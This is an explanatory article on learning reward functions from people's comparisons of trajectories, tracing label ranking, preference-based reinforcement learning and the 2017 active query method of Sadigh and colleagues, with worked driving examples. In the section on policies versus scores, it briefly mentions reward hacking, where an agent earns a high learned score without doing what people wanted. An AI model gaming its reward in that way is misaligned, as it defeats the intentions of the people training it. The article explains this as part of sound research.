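# Learning reward functions from comparisons of trajectories, and why the result depends on the training environments

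## Rewards, trajectories and what a comparison tells

Preference-based reward learning is a method for finding out what a person wants a machine to do. A program shows the person two short stretches of behaviour, such as two ways for a car to overtake, and the person picks the better one. After enough choices, the program fits a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, and the machine then acts to score well. The method is best known for its use in training large language models, where people compare pieces of text. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, applied it to robots and cars that move continuously among other moving agents. They chose comparisons because people often find it hard to demonstrate the behaviour they want or to score it with a number. They also warned that the learned reward function depends strongly on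 the environments and behaviours seen in training.

### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. An environment is the world the agent acts in, with its layout, its dynamics (such as how a car responds to the brake) and any other agents. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes it formally as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a distribution over starting states. A trajectory is a finite sequence of states and actions, such as five seconds of driving. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its action in each state, possibly with some randomness.

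The reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers along it. Many authors also shrink later rewards by a discount factor before summing. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over the trajectories the policy produces in its environment.

Designers usually build the reward function on features: measured properties of behaviour such as distance from the lane edge, speed, or closeness to the next car. In the linear case each feature has a fixed weight, positive if more of it is good and negative if more of it is bad. Write w for the list of weights and Φ(ξ) for the feature totals over a trajectory ξ. The return is then

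R(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ),

which means: multiply each feature total by its weight and add up the results. Once someone has settled on the features, learning what a person wants comes down to finding w.

### Writing the reward, showing it or scoring it

The obvious course is for an engineer to write the weights down. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten of them closely. One of their tests sets two drives side by side. In one, the car does well until it crashes halfway to its destination; in the other, it stays parked. For nine of the ten publications they could work out the returns, and under seven of those nine reward functions the crash scored higher. The remaining two ranked the drives correctly but still put a low price on collisions. None of the nine demanded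 safer driving than a rough estimate for a legally drunk American of 16 or 17. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety is beside the point.)

Some reward functions leave out things that matter. A car whose reward counts progress but not comfort, for example, can learn to accelerate and brake harshly. Other features reward a habit of good drivers rather than an outcome anyone cares about, so a penalty on changing lanes also penalises moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. The weights mostly come from trial and error. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen theirs, and all eight had started with a linear reward function, watched the resulting policy, and adjusted weights or features until they were satisfied. Such tuning can fit the reward function to the setting where it was tuned, leaving its effects elsewhere unknown.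 Five years later, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) still called reward design a significant bottleneck in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*.

In inverse reinforcement learning, a person performs the task and a program infers a reward function under which that performance is good or nearly good. The engineer needs good performances instead of a formula. Kaufmann and colleagues note that even good demonstrations do not in general determine the reward function, and that it is hard for the resulting machine to outperform the person it learned from.

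People can find it hard to demonstrate a skill well with a robot arm. In *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching*, Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues (2012) asked 34 students with no background in robotics to teach skills to a humanoid robot by guiding its seven-jointed arm by hand. The goal-directed skills were fairly easy, such as stacking a block or closing the lid of a box, and the students could practise first. After continuous demonstrations, the robot succeeded fully for 16 students, succeeded partly for 9 and failed for 9. The students also taught gestures, such as a salute. Two animation experts rated these closer to perfect when the students had set a few still poses for the robot to connect than when they had guided the whole movement. Akgun and colleagues attributed this partly to the difficulty of moving seven joints smoothly. The study was about copying motions, and its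 learning algorithm may have caused some of the failures, but inverse reinforcement learning would have to learn from the same kind of demonstrations.

Most adults can demonstrate how they drive, but they may want something different from a car that drives them. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), 15 students drove a simulated course and returned later to ride along it as passengers. The simulated car drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's, and the student's own, which was smoothed and set in different scenery so that nobody would recognise it. Nine of the 15 preferred another style to their own on at least one task, and the students generally preferred more defensive driving (p = 0.012). On each task, 46 to 67 per cent of the students failed to identify their own style, while at least 80 per cent preferred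 the style they believed was theirs. The study is weak evidence about drivers in general, because it had only 15 students, a simulator that did not move and four styles to choose from. But it is enough to cast doubt on using a recording of someone's driving as a guide to what that person wants as a passenger.

The remaining option is to ask people to judge trajectories, either by scoring each one or by comparing them in pairs. People can be faster and more accurate at comparing than at scoring, although scores seem more informative because any two of them also give a ranking. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested whether rankings derived from scores are as accurate as direct comparisons. It reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 participants in each. Some participants gave numerical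 answers, while others said which of two items had the larger value. The researchers then converted the numbers into rankings and counted the errors. For distances between cities, 46 per cent of the rankings derived from numbers were wrong, against 17 per cent of the direct comparisons. The median participant took 305 seconds to give the numbers and 84 seconds to make the comparisons.

In all seven experiments, people made fewer errors and took less time when comparing items than when scoring them, although the difference was sometimes small. For advertising taglines, where no correct answer existed and an error meant a disagreement between participants, the error rates were 29 per cent for comparing and 31 per cent for scoring. Shah and colleagues suggest that people do not compare two things by first scoring each. Someone scoring a single item also has nothing to compare it with, so they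 have to keep a private scale steady from one item to the next. None of the seven tasks involved judging movement, so applying results from tasks such as estimating city distances to judging robot arms relies on analogy. Knox and colleagues make a similar but more cautious claim about driving, that people find it difficult to score trajectories consistently, whereas judging one better than another is sometimes easy.

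### What comparisons cost

The case for comparisons is weaker than their popularity suggests. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) attributes their wide use to an assumption that people find them easier than absolute scores, which some researchers now question. Kharyal and colleagues favour coarse ratings, in which a person watches one trajectory at a time and labels it bad, neutral or good. They cite a 2024 study by White and colleagues in which people found rating less effort than comparing. This does not really conflict with the Mechanical Turk results, because those participants had to give actual numbers, and choosing one of three labels requires far less precision than estimating a distance in miles. There is therefore good evidence for preferring comparisons to fine numerical scores, but whether they are better than a three-point scale is an open question.

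Comparisons are also a slow way to learn a reward function. Each answer gives at most one bit of information, while the reward function may have many continuous weights. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) considered learning from comparisons alone so inefficient that they used demonstrations as well. Kharyal and colleagues add that a comparison doesn't show how much better the chosen trajectory is, or whether either trajectory is good. How far this criticism holds depends on how a program interprets the answers.

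### From an answer to a reward function

To learn anything from an answer, a program needs a preference model: an assumed link between the person's reward function and the probability of each answer. The usual one is the logistic model, also known as the Bradley–Terry model after two statisticians who published it in 1952. For trajectories A and B it gives

P(A chosen over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))].

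Dividing the top and bottom of the middle expression by exp(R(A)) gives the one on the right. If the returns are equal, the probability is one half. It rises to 0.73 when A's return is higher by 1, and to 0.95 when it is higher by 3. Under this model, people sometimes make mistakes, mostly when the returns are close. The model also assumes that people judge by return, but they don't always. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes comparisons in which most labellers preferred the segment with the lower true return because the other looked clumsy.

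Only the difference between the two returns appears in the right-hand expression. Adding a constant c to the score of every trajectory multiplies both exponentials in the middle expression by exp(c), which cancels, so the probability of each answer stays the same. Two passengers who see the same gap between two drives are therefore equally likely to prefer the first, even if one passenger finds both drives excellent and the other finds both dreadful. Shah and colleagues set the constant by convention, making the scores sum to zero. Losing the constant doesn't matter when a machine only has to pick the best available trajectory, since the constant changes every score equally. But Kharyal and colleagues are right that no number of comparisons can show whether either option is good in absolute terms.

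A single answer doesn't show how strongly someone prefers one trajectory to another, but the strength can be estimated from how often they choose it. If someone picks A over B about 73 times in 100, the model estimates that A's reward is higher by about 1. In practice nobody answers the same question a hundred times, so a program has to infer the difference from answers to many different questions. The estimate also depends on how accurately the model describes human error.

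Let φ = Φ(A) − Φ(B) be the feature difference. For a linear reward function, the gap is then R(A) − R(B) = w·φ, and the features of the two trajectories affect the answer only through φ.

Suppose a passenger minds two things, drifting over the lane markings and hard braking, with weights −0.8 and −0.6. Trajectory A contains one drift and two hard brakes, so its features are (1, 2). Trajectory B contains three drifts and one hard brake: (3, 1). The returns are

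R(A) = −0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −2

R(B) = −0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = −3

The gap between the two scores is 1, so the passenger chooses A with probability 0.73. The feature difference φ = (−2, 1) gives the same gap, since w·φ = 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. Adding 10 to both scores makes them 8 and 7, which leaves the gap and the probability unchanged.

The program has the features and the passenger's answer, and must estimate the weights. Trajectory A has two fewer drifts than B and one more hard brake, so a choice of A suggests that a hard brake is less than twice as bad as a drift. This evidence is weak, because a passenger with weights (−0.28, −0.96), who minds hard braking more than three times as much as drifting, would give A a reward of −2.2 and B a reward of −1.8, and would still choose A 40 per cent of the time. The standard procedure is maximum likelihood. For each candidate reward function, the program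 multiplies the probabilities of all the answers it has received, and it keeps the candidate with the largest product. After this one answer, the first set of weights has a value of 0.73 and the second has 0.40.

The answer came from one stretch of road, but the learned weights will be used on others. As Kaufmann and colleagues point out, a learned reward function is usually meant to train an agent, not to predict further comparisons, and the agent may face situations that nobody judged. The person's preferences may also change with the situation. In the simulator study by Basu and colleagues, the preference for more defensive driving was statistically significant on only two of the four tasks. On another task, where a slowing car ahead forced a lane change on the expressway, the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving. This raises the question of when a reward function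 learned from such answers holds in a place where nobody asked any questions.

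## Before 2017: from label ranking to comparing behaviour

In label ranking, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from cases that each include some facts of the form "this option ranks above that one", then tries to predict the order of preference among the same options in a new case. Sadigh and colleagues took the idea of training on relative judgements from this field. *Label Ranking by Learning Pairwise Preferences* (Brinker, Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier, 2007) described a method that breaks the task into pairwise comparisons. Hüllermeier, Fürnkranz and colleagues published the journal version under the same title in 2008.

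### Ranking a fixed set of labels

A label-ranking problem has cases x, each with a list of features, and a finite set of k labels. Each training case comes with some pairwise preferences between labels, which may be incomplete or contradict one another. The program must learn a function from these preferences that maps any case x to an ordering of all k labels.

Suppose the cases are moments in traffic, with features such as the distance to the car ahead, and the labels are "brake", "hold speed" and "change lane". Driving instructors have judged a few hundred moments, often comparing only two of the three options. The pairwise method trains a separate binary model for each pair of labels. The model for "brake" versus "hold speed" learns only from the moments where an instructor compared those two. With k labels there are k(k−1)/2 pairs, so three labels need three models and 17 labels need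 136.

For a new moment, each model gives the probability that one label of its pair ranks above the other. Say the three models give 0.6 for braking above holding speed, 0.6 for braking above changing lane, and 0.9 for holding speed above changing lane. Each label then collects its probabilities as votes:

brake: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2

hold speed: 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3

change lane: 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5

Holding speed comes first, even though braking wins both of its comparisons. The three probabilities above would arise if, out of ten instructors, five ranked the options brake, hold, change; one ranked them brake, change, hold; and four ranked them hold, change, brake. Braking would have six first places and four last places, for an average position of 1.8, while holding speed would average 1.7. A label's vote total is k minus its average position, so voting sorts the labels by average position. Hüllermeier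 and colleagues proved that, if the pair models give correct probabilities, this ranking has the smallest expected squared error in the positions. Putting braking first would instead minimise the expected number of pairs in the wrong order, and wouldn't require retraining any of the models.

Because each model learns separately, the three models' predictions can also form a cycle, with braking above holding, holding above changing lane, and changing lane above braking. Voting still turns such a cycle into a ranking, unless labels tie. The rival methods also learned from comparisons, but they avoided cycles by fitting a scoring function for each label and sorting the labels by score.

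The tests covered ten datasets. In five, a simple statistical classifier ranked the classes, and in the other five, measurement times were ranked by the activity of yeast genes. These rankings served as the "preferences", so none of the datasets recorded what a person liked. Accuracy, measured by Kendall's tau (−1 for a reversed ranking, 1 for a perfect one), ranged from 0.92 on a set of 178 wines to 0.125 on one of the yeast sets. The pairwise method was about as accurate as the best competing method and usually much faster to train.

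All of these figures come from cross-validation. The researchers split each dataset into ten parts and tested the program on each part in turn after training it on the other nine. The program therefore had to rank labels for wines it had not seen, but these came from the same collection as the wines it had learned from. Good results are evidence only about new cases similar to those in training. In the traffic example, a ranker trained and tested on motorway moments could score very well without anyone finding out what it recommends in a car park.

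### Actions as labels, states as cases

A policy chooses an action in each state, which can be treated as a label-ranking problem with states as the cases and actions as the labels. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, based a learning algorithm on this correspondence. They wanted to avoid numerical rewards that somebody has to make up, and cited an earlier study of chemotherapy schedules whose reward function counted a patient's death as −60.

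The algorithm starts with a random policy and a sample of states. In each sampled state, it tests every action in a simulator by taking the action once, letting the current policy make all the later choices, and recording the result. It repeats each of these rollouts several times because the outcome is partly random. Wherever one action does significantly better than another, it stores that preference with the state. It then trains a label ranker on all the stored preferences. The ranker becomes the new policy, which always takes the top-ranked action, and the process repeats with new rollouts.

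Fürnkranz and colleagues compared their ranking version with an older algorithm that stored an example only if a single action beat all the others. They used two standard simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car out of a valley, and varied the number of actions from 3 to 17. With nine actions, the older algorithm could learn from 27 per cent of the sampled states in the pole task and 15 per cent in the car task, compared with 78 and 54 per cent for the ranking version. The ranking version could use more states because two actions are often equally good, which leaves no single winner, but both may still be clearly better than a third. As the number of actions grew, the older algorithm found a good policy less often, while the ranking version's success rate hardly changed.

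The program derived the preferences from the simulator's numerical reward, not from people's judgements. The experiment therefore shows that comparisons make good use of rollouts, but it did not test how well people could supply them. The chemotherapy task came closer to the original aim because nobody had to assign a numerical value to a death, although the outcomes still came from simulated patients. A treatment that the patient survived ranked above one that the patient did not. Between two treatments that the patient survived, one was better only if it was at least as good on both toxicity and final tumour size. Many pairs therefore had no winner, and the algorithm learned from the others.

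Single actions are hard for a person to compare. Whether braking is better than holding speed, for example, depends on what the car does over the following seconds, which the person would have to imagine. The algorithm uses rollouts to simulate this. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, argue that whole trajectories are the easiest thing for a person to compare, because the outcome is visible. However, the program then has to work out which moments in the trajectory led to the preference. Most methods also required both trajectories to start in the same state. If one car starts behind a lorry and the other on an empty road, a preference for the second may reflect the lorry rather than the driving.

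### Comparing stretches of behaviour

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, used pairs of short clips from a common starting state to learn a policy directly, with no reward function in between. Their 2012 method assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the clip that looks more like it. Write θ for the parameters of a possible target policy, and d(A, θ) for the average distance between clip A and the clips that this policy would produce from the same start. The preference model is then

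P(A chosen over B) = F([d(B, θ) − d(A, θ)] / σ),

where F is the S-shaped cumulative curve of the normal distribution, equal to one half at zero, and σ sets how often the expert errs. This is close to the logistic model, with nearness to an ideal in place of return. After each answer the program updates a probability distribution over θ.

The queries came from that same distribution. In the simpler strategy, the program draws a starting state from a distribution the designer supplies, draws two policies that both fit the answers so far, and runs them. If they behave differently enough, it shows the expert the two clips. The other strategy generates many candidate pairs and picks the one whose answer should change the distribution over policies most, which takes about ten times as much computation. For driving out of a valley, it took more than 500 random queries to match 50 chosen this way.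 For a swinging two-link robot, 25 random queries were enough, so the more sophisticated strategies had little room to improve on them.

The expert was a program that knew the target policy and answered according to the assumed preference model. Real people would probably have needed more questions, since their errors may not follow that model.

One of the tasks, balancing a bicycle, shows how much can depend on where the clips begin. From most starting positions, the bicycle is already falling and no policy can keep it upright. Good and bad riders then produce nearly the same clip, so the program learns almost nothing from comparing them. Wilson and colleagues therefore restricted the starting states to positions close to balance. This removed much of the need for clever query selection, and even random queries worked about as well as chosen ones.

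Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) instead learned a utility, a score for a whole trajectory, in *APRIL*. They had swarms of robots in mind, where an expert may recognise good collective behaviour but be unable to say what each robot should do. In each round, the robot demonstrates a new policy and the expert compares it with the best demonstration so far. The program builds the features without expert knowledge, by grouping similar sensor and motor readings into clusters. It then describes a trajectory by a vector u, which gives the share of time the robot spends in each cluster. The utility is w·u, a weighted sum of these shares, as in the linear reward function.

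An earlier version of the method fitted the weights by finding the smallest w that gave each preferred trajectory a clear lead over its rival, with a penalty for exceptions. This gives a weight of zero to any cluster the robot has never visited, because the cluster's share of time is zero in every trajectory the expert has seen and its weight therefore affects none of the comparisons. The zero reflects a lack of data, not the expert's indifference. If a known cluster has a negative weight, the robot raises its score by moving from there into an unknown cluster, whatever the expert would think of the unknown one.

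Akrour and colleagues noticed the zero weights because those weights gave the robot no reason to explore. They therefore considered all the weight lists that fit the expert's answers, rather than only the smallest. For each list, the program computes the utility of the proposed demonstration and of the current best, and keeps the higher of the two. It then averages these values across the lists and looks for the proposal with the highest average. A new policy that might be excellent can then be tried even if its score under the single best-fitting w is mediocre. Akrour and colleagues report that a couple of dozen comparisons were enough to learn a competent policy on the valley task and on simulated cancer treatment.

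Two years later, *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) presented the same loop as a way of programming computers. The computer shows the user two solutions, updates its estimate of the user's utility based on which one the user prefers, and searches for a better solution to show next. The method also allows for users whose judgement is unreliable.

Jain and colleagues applied comparisons to robot motion in work from 2013 and 2015. As Wirth and colleagues describe it, a path planner generates candidate trajectories at random, and the user can also correct a trajectory by hand, which counts as preferring the corrected version. The program learns a linear utility over features designed for the task, and its update is very simple. With φ for the feature difference, taken as preferred trajectory minus the other, and α for a small step size, it replaces w by

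w + αφ.

The earlier passenger chose the drive with two fewer drifts and one more hard brake, so φ = (−2, 1). If the weights start at zero and α is 0.1, they become (−0.2, 0.1). The program now rates hard braking as good, because the preferred drive in its only comparison had more of it. Suppose the next pair has equal numbers of drifts and the passenger picks the drive with two fewer hard brakes. Then φ = (0, −2) and the weights become (−0.2, −0.1), which at least have the right signs, but the error would have stayed without a pair like this one.

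### Policies or scores

These methods differ in what they learn. The machine ultimately needs a policy, and learning one directly avoids a possible source of error. But a policy only specifies what to do, whereas a score can also rank trajectories that nobody has judged, so the program can search through many of them between questions. Some policy-learning methods also need many answers. Wirth and colleagues describe one that compares policies through pairs of their trajectories and needs fresh preferences for every pair of policies. They also argue that a reward for single states and actions transfers more easily to other settings than a policy or a long-run value, because it does not depend on the dynamics. Their argument applies to a correct reward function, but one inferred from a handful of comparisons may still reflect accidental features of the setting, as the weight on hard braking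 did.

Some researchers still favour learning policies without a reward model. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues consider learned reward models vulnerable to reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing what people wanted, and they regard learning from trajectory comparisons as more robust. But leaving out the reward model does not remove the dependence on the data. Their setting includes earlier comparisons that may be biased or come from a different distribution than the one that matters.

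### Why trajectories are not labels

Sadigh and colleagues kept relative judgements as the training signal and used them to learn a reward function. Pairwise label ranking would not have worked for a car, because it needs a short list of options. Suppose a car had only five steering positions and five pedal positions, and its controls could change once every half-second for five seconds. From a single starting point it would have 25¹⁰ possible trajectories, about 95 trillion, and a model for every pair would mean more than 10²⁷ models. Real steering and braking are continuous, so there are infinitely many possible trajectories. The program also can't offer an arbitrary path as an option, because a trajectory has to obey the dynamics, which means that some sequence of steering and braking must produce it from the starting state.

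Hüllermeier and colleagues distinguish label ranking from object ranking. In label ranking, a label such as "brake" is only a name, so a model can learn nothing about labels that are missing from its training data. Objects have features, so one learned function can order objects that were not in the training data. They trace the idea to Tesauro's comparison training, in which a neural network with two identical halves learns which of two states is preferable. After training, one half can score a single state on its own. A trajectory with its feature totals is an object in this sense, and a single list of weights w applies to every trajectory a car could drive. Although the 2017 method draws on label ranking, it is closer to object ranking.

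In a label ranker, every pair model takes the case as an input, so the program can learn to rank braking above holding speed in fog and below it on a clear road. A linear reward function uses the same weights in every scenario, so it can learn this only if some feature measures the fog. If the passenger's priorities shift with the weather and no feature captures this, the learned weights will depend on how much fog there was in the training drives.

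Continuous motion also makes it harder to find good queries. Earlier methods mostly picked queries from a finite or sampled set of candidates, and Wilson and colleagues drew starting states from a distribution specified in advance. For a car in traffic, a query consists of two sequences of steering and braking, a starting state and the movements of the other cars. Sadigh and colleagues expected that sampling would rarely find an informative combination in so large a space, so their program constructed the whole query by optimisation.

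## The 2017 method of Sadigh and colleagues

In this method, a program keeps a probability distribution over the weights w. It repeatedly constructs the pair of trajectories whose comparison should narrow that distribution most, shows the pair to a person, and updates the distribution with the answer. The designer supplies the features, the dynamics, the length of a trajectory and the number of questions. Sadigh and colleagues said they let the program choose the questions because the result depends on the training environments and trajectories. Each question includes a traffic situation and two ways of driving through it, so the program also chooses part of the environment it learns from.

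### Two drives in one scenario

A trajectory in traffic contains the actions of every car. The method divides it into two parts. The first, the scenario, consists of the starting state s and the whole sequence of actions o of the other agents. The second is the sequence of actions of the one car whose reward function the program is learning. The dynamics are deterministic, so the two parts determine everything that happens. A query has one scenario and two candidate sequences for that car, a and b. Trajectory A follows from (s, o, a) and trajectory B from (s, o, b).

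Suppose the passenger's car starts slightly behind a van in the next lane, and two seconds later the van pulls across in front of it. In trajectory A the passenger's car brakes hard, and in trajectory B it swerves over the lane markings. The van moves identically in both, so a preference for A can't be due to a difference in the van's behaviour. Most earlier methods already started both trajectories in the same state, and this method also fixes what other road users do afterwards.

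The drawback is that the other cars' movements are fixed in advance. If the passenger's car cuts in front of the van in one of the drives, the van carries on exactly as it does in the other, whereas a real driver would probably brake. The passenger is therefore judging how a car should behave among vehicles that don't react to it. This may not matter much in a clip of a few seconds, but it matters most when cars interact closely, which is also when people's preferences are likely to be strongest.

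If steering and pedals can again change every half-second for five seconds, a query with one other car consists of 68 numbers. Each of the three sequences of actions requires 20, and the remaining 8 give the position, heading and speed of each car at the start.

### What an answer does to the weights

Before the first question, the method treats every list of weights w in the unit ball as equally likely. The unit ball is the set of all w whose squared entries add up to at most 1; with two features it is a disc. This prior favors neither positive nor negative weights for any feature, so it includes passengers who like hard braking.

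The size of w is limited because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every ranking of trajectories unchanged. A passenger with weights (−8, −6) ranks all drives the same way as one with weights (−0.8, −0.6). But in the model, larger weights make the passenger's answers more consistent. For the feature difference φ = (−2, 1) from the earlier example, weights of (−0.8, −0.6) give a 0.73 chance of choosing A, while weights half as large give 0.62. Within the ball, the direction of w represents what the passenger cares about, and its length represents how consistently the passenger answers. The limit therefore also caps that consistency. For this query, no w in the ball gives either answer a probability above 0.90, and that cap would change if the designer measured the features in different units.

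Write I = +1 if the person chooses A and I = −1 if the person chooses B. The program updates its distribution by Bayes' rule, using the logistic preference model:

p(w | I) ∝ p(w) · 1/[1 + exp(−I w·φ)].

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The program multiplies the probability of each w by the chance that a passenger with those weights would have given the observed answer. It keeps the whole distribution, rather than only the best-fitting w as maximum likelihood would, because it uses the remaining uncertainty to choose the next question.

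The lecture *Alignment and Active Learning in HRI* (Zhao, 2024) makes the method's update easy to follow by replacing the continuous range of weights with six candidates. The example here uses four. Suppose the passenger's weights on drifts and hard brakes are one of the four lists below, each with probability 0.25, and the query again has φ = (−2, 1), so trajectory A has two fewer drifts and one more hard brake.

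| Weights (drift, hard brake) | w·φ | Chance of choosing A | Probability after "A" | Probability after "B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.8, −0.6) | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| (0, −1) | −1.0 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| (−1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

The fourth column is each chance in the third divided by their total (0.73 + 0.60 + 0.27 + 0.88 = 2.48). The answer "A" makes the passenger who minds only drifting more likely and the one who minds only hard braking less likely, but it doesn't rule the second passenger out. The average of the four lists moves from (−0.60, −0.60) to (−0.74, −0.48).

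Each further answer updates the probabilities by the same multiplication. Suppose the next query has φ = (−1, 1), meaning that A has one fewer drift but one more hard brake than the other trajectory. If the passenger again chooses A, the probability of (−1, 0) rises to 0.46 and that of (0, −1) falls to 0.05.

### Choosing the question

The program picks the next query using a quantity called volume. The volume left after an answer is the sum of the updated probabilities before they are rescaled to sum to 1. In the example, each candidate starts at 0.25, and the answer "A" multiplies these probabilities by 0.73, 0.60, 0.27 and 0.88. That leaves a volume of 0.62, so the answer has removed 0.38. The answer "B" would have left 0.38 and removed 0.62.

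The less expected answer always removes more. Averaged over the four candidates, the passenger had a 0.62 chance of choosing A, and this is also the volume that "B" would remove. Since nobody knows the answer in advance, the program scores a query by the smaller of the two removals, here 0.38, and looks for the query with the highest score. In full, it solves

max over s, o, a, b of min{ E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] },

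where E is the average over the current distribution of w. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, write the problem in this way, with the starting state and the other agents' actions explicitly among the things to choose.

The four candidates are still equally likely in the next two queries. In the first, trajectory A has two fewer drifts and one fewer hard brake than B, so φ = (−2, −1). A passenger matching any of the four candidates would have no reason to prefer B. The average chance of "A" is 0.85, so the score is only 0.15. A passenger would find this question easy, and the program would learn almost nothing from the answer. In the second query, A has one fewer drift but one more hard brake, so φ = (−1, 1). Two of the candidates favour A and two favour B, and the score is 0.50.

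No query can score higher than 0.50, because under the logistic model the two removals always add up to 1. The program is therefore looking for the question whose answer it can predict least well. (Two identical trajectories would also score 0.50, a flaw that Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Asking Easy Questions*.)

### Building it

The score depends on the query only through φ, but φ has to come from two trajectories that the car can drive. The program may therefore choose φ only from the feasible set F, which contains every feature difference that two such trajectories can produce within a single scenario. F cannot be listed explicitly because its shape depends on the dynamics, the features and the traffic, so the program searches over the starting state and the controls and computes φ from them.

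The program first draws a sample of weight lists from the current distribution and replaces each average in the objective with an average over the sample. Bıyık and Sadigh used 1,000 lists in their later experiments. The program draws the lists with an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, which repeatedly proposes a random step from the current w to a new one. It always accepts a step to a more probable w, and it accepts a step to a less probable one with a chance equal to the new w's probability divided by the current one's. After the answer "A" in the example, it would accept a step from (−0.8, −0.6) to (0, −1) 37 per cent of the time, which is 0.27 divided by 0.73. Because the algorithm uses only ratios, it never has to work out the total volume. "Adaptive" means that it adjusts the size and direction of its proposals to the shape of the distribution it has found so far.

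This kind of sampling can fail badly when a distribution has several separate peaks, because the walk may never leave the first one it reaches. The distribution here can't have separate peaks because it is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. The uniform prior on the ball and the logistic function of w are both log-concave, and multiplying log-concave functions gives another one, so the distribution stays log-concave however many questions the passenger answers. This argument depends on the reward function being linear in the weights.

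To speed up the sampling, the method replaces the logistic function with

min(1, exp(I w·φ)).

This leaves the probability of every w that agrees with the answer untouched, and shrinks the others by more the more strongly they disagree. It never exceeds 1, and it equals 1 at w = 0 for any answer to any query, so the walk can always start from zero. With the logistic function, the program would first have to solve an optimisation problem to find the peak. (A printed listing of the algorithm has I outside the exponential, as min(1, I exp(w·φ)). That must be a misprint, because it would make probabilities negative whenever the person chose B.)

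The simpler function loses some information. After "A" in the example, its multipliers are 1, 1, 0.37 and 1, and the new probabilities are 0.30, 0.30, 0.11 and 0.30. The three passengers who would prefer A are now equally likely, although one prefers it only slightly and another strongly. The logistic update separated these two, giving 0.24 to the one with the slight preference and 0.36 to the one with the strong preference. Over many well-chosen questions the loss may be small, since later questions can still separate the candidates.

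Using the sample, the program can improve a query in small steps. The score changes smoothly with φ, and if the features are smooth, φ changes smoothly with the starting state and every steering and pedal input. The program can then calculate which small change to each would raise the score fastest. In the earlier example, where φ = (−2, 1) and the score is 0.38, the slope is about 0.10 for an extra drift in A and 0.13 for an extra hard brake. The program therefore looks for changes that make A slightly worse compared with B, until the choice between them is as close as it can make it. Counts of drifts and hard brakes jump from one whole number to the next, so a real implementation needs smooth features, such as a penalty that grows gradually as the car nears the edge of its lane.

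Bıyık and Sadigh describe the optimiser as a quasi-Newton method, which uses the slopes from earlier steps to estimate how the score curves and choose better steps. It climbs to a nearby peak of the score, but this may not be the highest, because the relation between controls and features can be complicated enough to produce many peaks. The method is also slow, since the program must solve a new optimisation problem before every question while the passenger waits. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, call this way of constructing queries extremely slow, and report that participants in the 2019 study by Palan and colleagues, which also built its queries from scratch, had raised concerns about the speed.

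### Choosing the situation as well

Wilson and colleagues had restricted the bicycle's starting positions by hand. In the 2017 method, the optimisation that shapes the two drives also chooses where the cars start and what the other cars do. If the current weights leave it unclear how the passenger would trade off a swerve against a hard brake, the program can move the van closer and have it pull out earlier, so that the passenger's car has to do one or the other. On an open road, both drives could avoid swerving and braking altogether, and comparing them would not show how the passenger makes that trade-off.

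Recorded driving rarely includes a choice between two bad outcomes, such as hitting a barrier or hitting the car in front, and a data set of ordinary journeys may not include any. An autonomous car still needs a reward function that covers such choices. A program that builds its own scenarios can be used to ask people directly which outcome they prefer.

Comparisons are much more practical than demonstrations when a program invents the driving situations. A person can compare two drives just by watching them, but to demonstrate good driving they would have to drive a simulated car by remote control, because the program can't rearrange real traffic to create the situation.

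The method only partly addresses the dependence on training environments. It can vary the starting state and the other agents' actions, but the designer fixes the road layout, the number of cars, the dynamics and the features. If the designer simulates only a straight motorway, every question will be about a straight motorway. In their experiments a year later, Bıyık and Sadigh also fixed the actions of any other agents to make the trajectories more realistic. An optimiser that controls the other cars will use whichever movements best separate the candidate reward functions, and real drivers may never make those movements.

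The program chooses scenarios by how much an answer would reveal about w, regardless of where the car will eventually drive. That is reasonable if a single list of weights describes the passenger everywhere, since any scenario that reveals the weights is then as good as any other. If the passenger's priorities shift between situations, as in the fog example, the learned weights will reflect whatever mixture of situations the optimiser selected.

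### What the guarantee covers

The 2017 method is greedy, meaning that it chooses each question without taking later ones into account. This may not produce the best series of questions, because a question that looks mediocre now might make two excellent ones possible later. Finding the best series is NP-hard, as Bıyık and Sadigh note, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general.

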